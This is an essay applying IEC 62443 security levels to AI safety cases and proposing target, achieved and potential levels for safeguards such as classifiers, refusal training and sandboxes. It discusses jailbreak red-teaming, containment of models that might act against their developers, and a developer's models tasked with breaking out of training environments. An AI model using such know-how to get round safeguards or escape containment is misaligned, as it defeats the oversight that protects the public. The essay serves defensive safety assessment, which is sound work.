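# Target, achieved and potential safeguard levels in AI safety cases

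## What a safety case claims about an AI system's safeguards

Companies that build advanced AI systems use safeguards, which are measures that make harm from the system less likely. Some have begun to write safety cases, documents in which they argue that their safeguards are good enough. AI developers adopted this format from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case might include the claim "our safeguards protect against a skilled individual attacker". This claim can be read in at least three ways, and a system can satisfy one reading but not another.

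The sentence may state an aim. It would then mean that the developer considered who might misuse the system, decided that a skilled person working alone was a serious worry, and set out to build protection that would stop them. Read this way, the sentence could be true before the developer had built any of that protection.

A safety case may instead report that a skilled person working alone tried and failed to get dangerous help from the version of the system that customers use today.

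A safety case may instead describe what the product could do under other settings. For example, a filter might score every request for danger and block the ones above a threshold. At its strictest setting, it might stop a skilled attacker but also block many chemistry students. If the developer therefore ran it on a looser setting that let the attacker through, a test report on the strict setting would be accurate, but a customer would learn almost nothing from it about the system on sale.

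The IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems distinguish target, achieved and capability levels. In AI, "capability" usually means what a model can do, so "potential level" is a clearer name for the third. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates the target level from the achieved level by recommending that developers state the requirement their safeguards should meet, list the safeguards, and then gather evidence of how well they work. None of its five steps covers the potential level, which is what the same safeguards could do if someone configured them differently.

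### The parts of a safety case

Much of the AI literature takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. Defence Standard 00-56 defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...". Both AISI and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quote this definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965.

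Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define "safe enough". In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. An objective can also be a comparison (a self-driving car should be at least as safe as a human driver) or a stand-in for risk, such as a limit on what the model can do. Buhl and colleagues think early AI safety cases may have to use stand-ins until methods for measuring risk improve.

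The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Almost anything relevant can serve as evidence for these claims, including test results, forecasts, expert judgement, mathematical proofs and records of how the company runs its procedures. A reviewer has to check that the claims do imply the objective and that the evidence supports each of them.

A safety case can easily omit the argument that links its evidence to its claim. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) rest their claim about novel cyberattacks directly on three pieces of evidence: the developer monitors for such attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and can take the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues, who write from safety engineering, object that a claim needs an argument as well as evidence. The objection is fair, because monitoring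 shows that the developer would probably notice a new kind of attack, but not that the attack would do little damage. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that harm could arrive faster than anyone can respond.

Buhl and colleagues also require the top claim to be about an outcome. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. "We followed the standard" and "we ran the best available tests" don't describe outcomes. Nor does a statement of what a developer aims to achieve, which is one reason it matters what the developer means by the attacker sentence.

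It is unclear how close any AI developer comes to this. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say in the AISI post *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI was still calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" in September 2026. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) included them among the processes the company had introduced.

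### Why the scope matters

The scope of a safety case sets the conditions under which its other claims hold. Buhl and colleagues want it to describe the system and its safeguards, who will have access and how, which later changes the case already allows for and which require a new one, how long the case stays valid, and what it assumes. In their sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI monitor flags suspected abuse to staff. The case includes a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools). Once actual gains use up the margin, the developer must write a new case.

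Much of this is configuration, meaning the settings under which a model or safeguard runs, such as thresholds, tools, permissions and user access. If the configuration changes, the old claim may no longer be true, even if the model is the same.

AISI researchers assessed data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data, as a safeguard for open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. In a finding published on 26 October 2026, they reported that filtering was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training by whoever has the model). The claim "filtering makes this model safe" might therefore hold for the version the developer released but fail for a fine-tuned copy, and the developer can't control which version people use.

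Other changes come from third parties. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions that they may release a new agent framework or find a new way around the safeguards, and users can then draw out abilities the model did not show before.

A claim about safeguards also depends on the setting. OpenAI judges its protections separately for research, practical work by its own staff and release to outsiders. During training, when it is least sure of the model's alignment, it relies on monitoring and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. It also says frontier training should have no live internet access. Evidence that those sandboxes work does little to show that the same model is well safeguarded when it operates on a customer's computer. The guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 were narrower still, covering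 the reinforcement-learning stage of training but not deployment, The Indian Express reported.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases cover too short a period. They say most cases defend a decision to deploy by reporting that testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one step among many. This seems right as a criticism of where the evidence comes from, but each claim still applies to a particular configuration. If anything, a case that runs from design to retirement has to specify the configuration more often.

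### Kinds of safeguard

AISI sorts safeguards against misuse into system, access and maintenance safeguards, and treats protection against model theft separately. The examples of misuse safeguards below come from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical developer offering an AI assistant to the public.

- **System safeguards** stop a user who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests, and classifiers, separate models that read the requests and the answers, block what gets past it.
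- **Access safeguards** keep threat actors out altogether. The developer checks identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police.
- **Maintenance safeguards** keep the others working. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) and retrains the assistant and its classifiers against them every 24 hours.
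- **Security of the weights** prevents theft of the model itself. A thief could run the model with none of the other protections.
- **Containment** restricts a model that might itself act against its developer's wishes. Sandboxes belong here, along with monitoring of what the model does.

### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

A developer can sometimes argue that a model is safe without relying on safeguards. Goemans and colleagues distinguish between an inability argument, which claims that the system cannot do some harmful thing "even absent any safeguards", and a control argument, which claims that it cannot do so "given existing safeguards". A control argument could more plainly be called a safeguard argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* divides safety cases about misuse in the same way.

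The template from Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument. In outline, the developer first picks the easiest attack that would still be a serious worry, such as a data analyst with no security training looking for weaknesses in the systems behind a country's power or water. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Next, the developer works out how people at different skill levels would score without the model's help, and then shows that the model cannot raise the analyst to the next attacker's skill level. The argument does not rely on safeguards, so its conclusion would hold even if they were switched off.

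Clymer and colleagues consider a hypothetical developer that cannot make an inability argument, because its tests showed that the model without safeguards gives real help towards large-scale harm. The whole case therefore rests on the safeguards, and it needs premises that an inability argument does not. The tested safeguards must be a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and the developer must keep the deployed ones in place and effective for as long as the model is available. If the developer tests a strict filter setting but deploys a loose one, the argument fails even if the test itself was good.

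In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on a model's inability to cause harm, but they did not expect this to last. It has not lasted for the strongest models, at least in cybersecurity. A safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, listed on OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page, covers the model's "critical cybersecurity capabilities". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines Critical as the higher of two thresholds, for abilities that could open up entirely new routes to severe harm. A developer can hardly argue that such a model is unable to help an attacker, so a safety case for cyber misuse has to rely on safeguards instead.

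### Attackers and testers

Both kinds of argument must specify a threat actor, the person or group that a safeguard has to stop, described by skill, resources and motive. "A skilled individual" is a loose description. Goemans and colleagues list seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state. The phrase could describe their "practitioner", who has three to ten years of professional experience and up to $1,000 to spend, or the "expert" one tier higher. Papers also define novices differently. The novice in Clymer and colleagues has little or no relevant experience but a budget of up to $30,000, about thirty times that of the novice in the cyber template. A safeguard that stops the novice with the smaller budget might only slow down the other.

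Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. How much effort is enough depends on the threat actor. Goemans and colleagues consider a test inadequate if it elicits less than that actor foreseeably could. An inadequate test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so an inability argument based on one would be worthless.

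A red team is a group of people or systems that attacks a safeguard to measure how well it works. In Clymer and colleagues' example, each member tries to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer) and records how long the member spent getting past the safeguards. OpenAI also uses its own strongest models as attackers, giving them the task of breaking out of its training environment.

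A red team's failure to break a safeguard is evidence for the safeguard only if the team was good. AISI says a developer needs positive reasons to trust the red team's search, for example that the attackers were capable and had a strong incentive to succeed. It also says the safety case should specify what limits the attackers worked under, including whether they could keep refining a jailbreak over many attempts, as real attackers usually can.

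### Three ways to defend the claim

A developer can defend the claim about the skilled attacker in at least three ways. It could state the target, achieved and potential levels separately, using the scheme from IEC 62443, so that a reader can see any gap between them. It could show that the system meets a standard fixed in advance. This approach fits the industry's habits, since *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports capability thresholds in every company policy that its original 2024 edition studied. Or the developer could estimate the remaining risk directly. Clymer and colleagues do this by converting the time a red team needs to get past the safeguards into an expected amount of harm, which they compare with a limit.

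## Target, achieved and capability levels in the IEC 62443 standards

The IEC 62443 series covers the controllers, computers and networks that run physical equipment in places such as factories, power grids and railways. ISASecure's *Quick Start Guide* lists well-known attacks on such systems, including Stuxnet, which hit uranium enrichment in Iran in 2010, and an attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) both publish the series, with identical technical content.

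Three parties usually help protect a plant. A supplier makes a controller and sells it to many customers. An integrator designs the control system for one plant, then installs and configures it. The plant owner, whom the standards call the asset owner, runs the system and is responsible for the risk. Each can make a true statement about how secure the controller is, and the three statements can differ. According to PLCnext's *Security levels*, a page of vendor documentation, the series has three types of level to accommodate these different points of view.

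Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, defines the three levels. The target level, SL-T, is the level the risk analysis requires. The capability level, SL-C, is the highest level a component or system can reach when correctly configured and integrated, regardless of the conditions at a particular site. The achieved level, SL-A, is the level the finished system reaches under the conditions at its site.

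*Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, 2020) states that a product must reach its SL-C without compensating measures, which are protections added around a product to make up for what it lacks. It also treats SL-A as a property of a plant in operation, so SL-A can't be measured from a design.

### Levels 1 to 4 and the attackers behind them

The series defines a security level as a measure of confidence that a system is "free from vulnerabilities and functions in the intended manner". This definition alone doesn't tell a supplier what to build. Part 3-3, which sets requirements for whole control systems, makes the levels usable by tying each one to a kind of attacker.

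| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation, no deliberate attack | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Level 1 addresses mistakes more than attacks, such as an operator opening the wrong screen and changing a setting. It therefore overlaps with ordinary safety engineering. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) compared the 41 requirements that Part 3-3 sets for level 1 with railway practice. Existing railway safety standards directly covered more than half, and railway systems usually met about another quarter anyway. Most of the rest concerned denial of service or the ability to trace who did what.

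Levels 3 and 4 assume the same means and skills, but level 4 assumes an attacker with more resources and higher motivation. None of the four properties falls as another rises, so the table has no row for a highly motivated amateur or for a rich attacker who uses simple tools. An owner worried about either has to pick the nearest row.

Some accounts add a level 0, meaning no protection. Braband rejects it for safety-related systems, arguing that it is hard to imagine one that needs no protection, even against accidents.

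The levels are also qualitative, as Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* points out. Safety engineers can attach a number to how far a protective function reduces risk. Level 3 carries no such number, and it doesn't imply that attacks will succeed less often than once in so many years. (The research organisation RAND uses similar labels for the protection of AI model weights, but its levels belong to a different scheme.)

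### Why a level is a list of seven numbers

A single number would hide a lot. The series therefore divides protection into seven "foundational requirements". CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft from the European electrotechnical standards body, describes each of them in fairly plain terms:

1. Identification and authentication control: reliably establishing which person, program or device wants access.
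2. Use control: holding each user to the actions they have permission for, and monitoring how they use those permissions.
3. System integrity: protecting the system against unauthorised changes.
4. Data confidentiality: preventing disclosure of information, both in transit and in storage.
5. Restricted data flow: dividing up networks so that data doesn't travel where it has no need to go.
6. Timely response to events: reporting violations, supplying evidence of them and correcting them promptly.
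7. Resource availability: keeping essential functions running when something degrades or blocks them.

Each of the seven foundational requirements gets its own level, and together the levels form a vector. Braband's example, (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2), would suit a part of a plant where the owner needs the strongest protection for logins, fairly strong protection against tampering, and hardly any for confidentiality.

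That last entry makes sense because a temperature sensor's reading is rarely secret, but the plant may depend on its being correct and arriving on time. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks Part 3 Network and System Security Sec 3* contrasts business IT, where protecting information may matter more, with control systems, which have to stay available and protect the plant. Encrypting everything can also complicate testing and maintenance, as Braband notes. If an owner had to apply one level to everything, a justified 4 for logins would also require a 4 for confidentiality, which would be expensive and possibly counterproductive.

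Four levels for each of seven requirements give 4⁷ = 16,384 possible vectors, or 5⁷ = 78,125 with level 0 included. These vectors can't all be ranked from least to most secure. For example, a system at (3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is neither more nor less secure than one at (1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so anyone checking an achieved vector against a target vector must compare them entry by entry.

### Dividing the plant and setting the target

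A whole plant rarely has a single security level vector. Part 3-2 (ISA, 2020) first requires the owner to define the system under consideration and partition it into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets that share security requirements. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements. In Braband's railway example, two safety zones communicate over a virtual private network, and the conduit consists of the gateways at either end and the connection between them.

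According to the Alliance's account, Part 3-2 requires owners to separate control systems from business systems, and safety-related assets from other assets. It also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, temporarily connected devices, and devices that connect through outside networks. Partitioning itself improves security because an intruder who breaks into one zone has not yet reached the others.

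The risk assessment then produces an SL-T for each zone and conduit. Accounts differ slightly on the timing. According to the Alliance, the owner specifies the SL-T after an initial, high-level assessment, and the integrator then carries out a more detailed one zone by zone. Dragos describes the SL-T as a result of the detailed assessment. Either way, the owner must approve the cybersecurity requirements specification, which records the target, before implementation can start.

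Part 3-2 doesn't prescribe a method for deriving an SL-T from a risk. The owner chooses one, preferably in line with how the organisation assesses other risks, and the risk matrix in Part 3-2 is only an example. A 2015 draft included a sample formula that computed SL-T from likelihood and impact scores, but the draft failed its vote and Braband criticised the arithmetic.

He suggests a method that needs no calculation. The analyst gives a zone (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), assumes that all the level 1 protections are in place, and rates each threat scenario on an agreed risk matrix. Suppose one scenario is still too risky because of weak logins and poorly managed permissions. The analyst raises the first two entries to get (2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and then rates every scenario again, because the change may have affected the others. If another scenario is too risky because of tampering, the analyst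 raises the integrity entry to 2. If that isn't enough, the analyst raises it to 3, which gives (2, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1). The process stops when all the risks are acceptable. I find such a vector useful mainly because each raised entry can be traced to the scenario that required it.

### Choosing products and installing them

Once the target is set, the integrator looks for products that can meet it. The supplier states a product's SL-C, the level it can support, for each foundational requirement, and an outside body can certify the claim. ISASecure, for instance, certifies components against Part 4-2 and control systems against Part 3-3. According to PLCnext, the SL-C of the chosen components should ideally correspond to the SL-T of their zone.

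A component's capability level often falls short of the target level, and the standards allow for that. ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 3-3* (2013) does not require every component to support every requirement at the target level, provided the control system as a whole reaches that level with the help of compensating measures. An integrator may have to rely on such measures because plants keep equipment for decades, sometimes for longer than the supplier supports it. The Alliance gives two examples. A firewall can restrict access to a vulnerable communication protocol, and if a machine cannot stop malicious software from running, staff can scan every removable drive before anyone plugs it in.

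SL-C therefore limits what a component contributes by itself, but not what a plant can achieve. A zone can end up better protected than any controller in it, even if the controllers are old, or worse protected, even if they are excellent.

The integrator installs and configures the products, then tests the technical measures with, for example, vulnerability scans, penetration tests and access-control tests. At handover, the owner should change the passwords and keys set by the integrator or supplier, since for some essential functions this may be the last chance before the plant starts running. The owner then operates the system and reassesses it periodically, while a maintenance provider watches for new threats and the supplier provides security updates.

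One company can fill several of these roles, and a supplier often does the integration too. The owner can delegate the work but stays accountable for the risk at every step.

### An example: multifactor login

Part 4-2 sets requirements for individual components. Under requirement CR 1.1, a component must be able to identify and authenticate everyone who uses an interface open to people, whether locally or over a network. The first of two enhancements to this requirement adds unique identification, so that each person has their own identity and not just a group or role login. The second adds multifactor authentication on all interfaces, so a user needs something more than a password, such as a physical token or a fingerprint.

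The 2019 edition assigns these to levels as follows, alongside three neighbouring requirements from the same family.

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR 1.1: human users | Identify and authenticate | Add unique identification | Add multifactor login | Same as level 3 |
| CR 1.2: software and devices | None | Identify and authenticate | Add unique identification | Same as level 3 |
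| CR 1.5: managing passwords, keys and tokens | Basic management | Same as level 1 | Add hardware protection | Same as level 3 |
| CR 1.7: password strength | Follow recognised guidelines | Same as level 1 | Add limits on reuse and lifetime for people | Add lifetime limits for all users, including software and devices |

A hypothetical controller that supports both enhancements of CR 1.1 satisfies that requirement at level 4, because level 4 adds nothing to level 3. The supplier can truthfully claim an SL-C of 4 for identification and authentication only if the controller also meets the rest of the family's requirements at that level. If it can expire people's passwords but not those of software and devices, its SL-C is limited to 3.

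The owner's SL-T for identification in this zone is 3. The integrator installs the controller and gives each operator a personal account, but leaves multifactor login switched off. There might be a good reason for this, since operators have to react fast when an alarm sounds, and Part 4-2 warns that authentication shouldn't get in the way of emergency actions.

The system as installed now meets CR 1.1 only at level 2, so its SL-A for identification is 2 at best, however well it meets the other requirements in the family. If the integrator had set up a single shared "operator" account, it would be 1. The target is still 3, and the supplier's claim of 4 is still true. Someone who saw only the product certificate would not know that the system falls short of its target.

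The owner can close the gap by having the integrator switch on multifactor login. If that would slow operators down too much, the owner can use compensating measures instead, perhaps a gateway that requires a second factor for remote connections and a badge lock on the control room. Whether these measures justify a rating of 3 is debatable, because the lock does nothing to stop an attacker who has entered the network by another route, and a level 3 attacker has the skills to look for such a route.

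The mapping of requirements to levels may change in Europe. CENELEC's draft amendment, which aims to align Part 4-2 with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, lists modifications to CR 1.1 and to the annex that contains the mapping.

### Who decides what level a plant has achieved

In Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the owner checks whether SL-A is at least equal to SL-T and turns to compensating measures if it isn't. This check is simple once SL-A is known, but SL-A is hard to determine.

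There is a fair amount of guidance on assessing SL-C. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), Part 6-2 of the series, specifies a method for evaluating components against Part 4-2, intended to give different evaluators the same results. CENELEC's draft would add a full evaluation method to the European version of Part 4-2.

SL-A has nothing comparable. Part 3-3 contains the requirements an assessor would naturally check a plant against, but its scope, reproduced in CSA Group's *CAN/CSA-IEC 62443-3-3, Industrial communication networks*, covers capability levels and explicitly excludes both SL-T and SL-A. The nearest thing to a method is in another 2025 document with the same series title, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), Part 2-2. An annex gives example methods for verifying a plant's protection: a detailed assessment based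 on requirements, a detailed one based on risk, and a simplified one based on questions. The annex is informative, which means that following it is optional. Part 2-2 as a whole is guidance, in a type of document that IEC automatically withdraws after four years.

The series defines SL-A and calls for owners to determine it, but largely leaves the method to their judgement. Two competent assessors could inspect the same plant and disagree, most obviously about how much credit to give a compensating measure. ISA asks designers to document such measures thoroughly so that SL-A reflects them. This documentation lets a later assessor see the reasoning, but doesn't establish that it is sound.

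The meaning of a level is also ambiguous. An assessor who works from requirements checks whether the plant has everything on the list for level 3, while one who works from risk judges whether the plant would stop a level 3 attacker. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used encryption method, a plant might still meet every requirement but fail to stop the attacker. The standards describe the levels in terms of attackers but implement them as lists of requirements, relying on expert opinion about which measures stop which attackers.

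An achieved level can also fall even if nobody changes the configuration. PLCnext mentions two possible causes, new attack methods and old user accounts that staff never delete. Part 2-2 therefore ties its operational rating to a given point in time.

### People and procedures get a separate rating

Security levels measure technical protection, so they don't cover work that people do, such as deleting old accounts. For policies and procedures, the series uses maturity levels, also numbered 1 to 4. In the Alliance's description, roughly, staff at level 1 do the work ad hoc or without documentation. At level 2 they have documented processes for it. At level 3 they demonstrably follow those processes and can repeat them. At level 4 they use measurements to improve the processes over time.

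In a login system, the controller's ability to enforce personal accounts affects its security level, while the owner's maturity level depends partly on whether somebody removes an operator's account on the day she leaves the company. A plant could do well on one scale and badly on the other. CSA Group's text refers readers to Part 2-1 for the non-technical requirements that a plant must meet to reach its target fully.

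Part 2-2 combines the two scales into security protection ratings. The target rating is what the owner wants. The implemented rating is what the measures can deliver, assuming staff follow the procedures reliably. The operated rating is what the plant has delivered at a given moment, with evidence that staff followed the procedures.

### Changes in the terms

The terms have changed since Part 3-3 used target, achieved and capability levels in 2013. Braband used the same three in 2016, but in 2017 he listed a target level, a "design" level and an achieved level, and explained the design level as the capability of the solution architecture. This differs slightly from SL-C, because a design level describes the arrangement that an integrator has drawn up for a particular system, whereas a supplier can state an SL-C for a controller without knowing who will buy it. Braband calls for additional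 physical or organisational measures if either the design level or the achieved level falls below the target.

Part 2-2 went through a similar change. The 2020 draft that the Alliance described had capability, target and achieved ratings. By 2025 these had become target, implemented and operated ratings, and the implemented rating roughly corresponds to Braband's design level. The document's list of abbreviations still includes SL-C for products, but not SL-T or SL-A.

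More changes are likely. Part 2-2 says the definition of a security level "is expected to evolve". *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) listed new editions of Parts 1-1, 3-3 and 4-2 as in progress in May 2026.

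## The case for stating three separate levels for AI safeguards

No published AI safety case appears to state target, achieved and capability levels for its safeguards the way IEC 62443 does for industrial controllers. Two works from 2026 contain parts of this idea.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) comes closest, with a method for turning test results into decisions about deploying AI systems that places each safeguard on a four-step ladder. A safeguard is "present" if it exists and is documented, and "designed" if a review has confirmed, among other things, that the model cannot bypass it. It is "observed" if tests show it meeting thresholds that the developer set beforehand, and "verified" if an independent party has checked those tests. The ladder grades how much reason there is to trust a safeguard rather than how strong an attacker it stops, so a modest filter that does what its developer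 claimed can reach the top step. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the method empirically.

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) uses audits of how an organisation manages AI in machines such as robotaxis to rate the current maturity of each practice, and compares it with a target, the maturity required for the risk. In a synthetic fleet of autonomous vehicles, 89.9% of the audit entries conformed to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached the "High-assurance" category. The scheme rates management practices rather than technical protection, and it has two levels, whereas IEC 62443 has three.

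The three levels, and the check that the achieved level is at least the target, come from IEC 62443. The definitions for AI safeguards, the layout of the argument and the method of choosing a remedy are new, and no standards body has reviewed them.

### What each level means for an AI safeguard

IEC 62443 defines its levels by kind of attacker, and an AI version can do the same. A rating of 3 then means that the safeguards stop the third kind of attacker on an agreed list.

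The **target level** is the strongest threat actor that the safeguards must stop for the remaining risk to be acceptable. The evidence for it is an assessment of who would want to misuse the model, how much the unprotected model would help them, and how bad the result would be. Tests of the safeguards can't support a target because they don't measure how much protection is needed. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer aims to reduce the risk to about that of a less capable model with no safeguards, and first has to turn its qualitative risk levels into numbers.

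A developer also has to fix the target before it sees any results, since otherwise it can lower the target until the system passes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which criticises AI companies for redefining the safety case, quotes one company's phrase "a robustness target set based on a safety case". A reviewer would want to know whether the developer set the target before testing, because a single safety case might both set the target and report that the system meets it.

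The **achieved level** is the strongest threat actor that the safeguards demonstrably stop in the live configuration, with the thresholds, tools, permissions and access rules that apply to users. The evidence comes from attacking that configuration and checking that the testers and users had the same system.

Small tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Srivastava gives a hypothetical case in which 12 of 40 failures lead to harm with a control switched off, and 1 of 80 with it switched on. The raw rates are 30% and 1.25%, so the control seems to remove about 96% of the harm. But if the assessor takes the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range for both rates, the control might leave as much as 41% of the harm.

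An achieved level also needs a version and a date. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for a coding agent at RobotCorp, an invented company. The safety case defines the agent's configuration as its model version, scaffold and permissions. The main claim covers three months, and every configuration must pass validation before the agent may merge code. If RobotCorp updates the configuration, the agent may not merge code again until the new configuration passes.

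Srivastava proposes a less strict approach, in which each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. Under his default rules, a small patch to a critical component requires a person to review the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a major change invalidates the evidence. This takes less work than starting again after every update, but his rules don't handle a long run of small patches that add up to a large change.

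Companies that build on someone else's model can find it hard even to know when to retest. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's owner may update it without notice. An application's achieved level could then change suddenly, even though its builder had changed nothing.

The **potential level** is the strongest threat actor that a safeguard could stop under its best workable settings. The evidence for it comes from the same kind of attack testing, run at those settings. Settings alone can change a system's level substantially. For example, *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) maps different configurations of one factory communication system to the security levels in a draft European standard. The system is at level 0 with its safety functions on but no cryptography; level 1 with message authentication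 codes, which reveal tampering; and level 3 with full encryption.

The word "workable" is an addition to the IEC definition, which requires only correct configuration. AI filters need this condition because they could otherwise stop every attacker by blocking every request. A developer should therefore state in advance how many harmless requests a workable setting may block and how much delay or computation it may add. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took roughly this approach, searching for the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful refusals under fixed limits on three sets of requests. On one set of longer conversations, for example, the limit was an increase of half a percentage point.

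Thresholds clearly count as settings, and so do most of the access controls listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), such as user verification, tiered access and permissions. Retraining a classifier is different because it can change the classifier's behaviour in ways that earlier tests never covered. It seems cleanest to treat a retrained classifier as a new safeguard that needs its own rating.

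Developers can estimate a potential level with little effort by replaying old attacks at a stricter threshold. This helps rule settings out, but it probably overestimates the level of those that survive, because the attackers were trying to beat a different setting.

### The argument for release

Suppose a developer wants to release a system in one configuration, to one group of users, until a stated date. The top claim is that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable under those conditions. It rests on three subclaims.

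1. The target is high enough. If the safeguards stop the threat actors it names, the residual risk is acceptable.
2. For every kind of harm in the case, the achieved level is at least the target level.
   - The testers attacked the live configuration, or a version that was no better protected.
   - The testers were at least as skilled, well equipped and persistent as the threat actor in the target.
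   - The results met a pass mark that the developer had set before testing.
3. The second subclaim will stay true until the stated date, because the developer controls changes, retests when it makes them, watches for new attacks, and will restrict or withdraw the system if the protection fails.

The top claim follows almost directly from these subclaims. If a given level of protection is enough, and the live system has at least that level and will maintain it throughout the period, then the risk is acceptable for that period.

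The argument does not use the potential level. If T, A and P are the target, achieved and potential levels for one kind of harm, release requires A ≥ T, and a high P cannot make up for a low A. Similarly, the supplier's rating of 4 did not make up for the plant leaving multifactor login switched off.

A ≥ T is necessary in this scheme but not sufficient, because a developer that should worry about skilled professionals could set its target at novices and easily meet it. Reviewers should therefore probably spend as long on the first subclaim as on the second.

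At least one developer already makes a similar comparison without using these names. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes a "Safeguards Report" that lists the routes to severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards performed, the remaining risk, and notable limitations. An internal group then judges whether these safeguards are sufficient for the model's capability level and deployment. The list does not include what the same safeguards could do at other settings.

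### Choosing a remedy

If the potential level can't support release, the best reason to state it is that it helps a developer decide what to do when the achieved level is too low.

| Levels for one kind of harm | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved is at least the target | The protection in use is enough | None for this kind of harm |
| Achieved is below the target, potential is not | The safeguard is good enough but set too loosely | Reconfigure it, then test the live system again |
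| Achieved and potential are both below the target | No workable setting is enough | Replace the safeguard, or supplement it with others |

A developer that stated only a target and an achieved level would know it had a problem but not which of the two remedies to try. It might spend months training a better classifier when changing a threshold would have been enough. The opposite mistake is worse, because the system might stay on sale while a team keeps adjusting thresholds on a filter that will never stop the attacker in question.

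After a developer supplements a safeguard, the system's achieved level can exceed the original safeguard's potential level, just as a factory zone can be better protected than any controller in it. The developer should therefore first compare the achieved level with the target level, and look at the potential level only if the achieved level falls short.

Another way to find a remedy is to look for what is holding the rating down. Surve and colleagues score each practice on five dimensions, such as monitoring and traceability, and identify the "binding constraint", the score or rule that keeps the practice from reaching the next level. The action they recommend depends partly on this constraint. A developer could do the same for a filter by studying the attacks that got through. In some cases this would be more informative than a potential level because it would show what a replacement would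 have to do better, though it wouldn't show whether a stricter setting would be enough.

How useful the potential level is probably depends on who configures the safeguard. If one company sells a classifier and hundreds of others choose its threshold, the seller can't know anyone's achieved level and can honestly state only a potential level. Each buyer then needs to know whether the product could meet the buyer's own target. IEC 62443 was developed around this division of labour. A developer that builds, configures and runs its own safeguards would lose little by keeping the potential level in its engineering notes.

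### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are made up. A company offers an AI assistant to the public and rates its protection on a scale of four attackers:

- Level 1 is a casual user who makes a few attempts.
- Level 2 is a determined novice with a week to spare.
- Level 3 is a skilled individual with a month and some paid tools.
- Level 4 is a well-funded team of experts.

A classifier gives every exchange about biology a danger score between 0 and 1, and blocks the exchange if the score reaches a threshold. For simplicity, it is the only safeguard the company counts against biological misuse. Before testing, the company decides that the classifier stops an attacker if the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that attacker's attempts succeed. It also decides that a threshold is workable if it blocks no more than 5% of harmless biology requests. Testers then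 act as each attacker against the classifier at each of two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.3 (strict) | Threshold 0.7 (loose) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 attempts that succeeded | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
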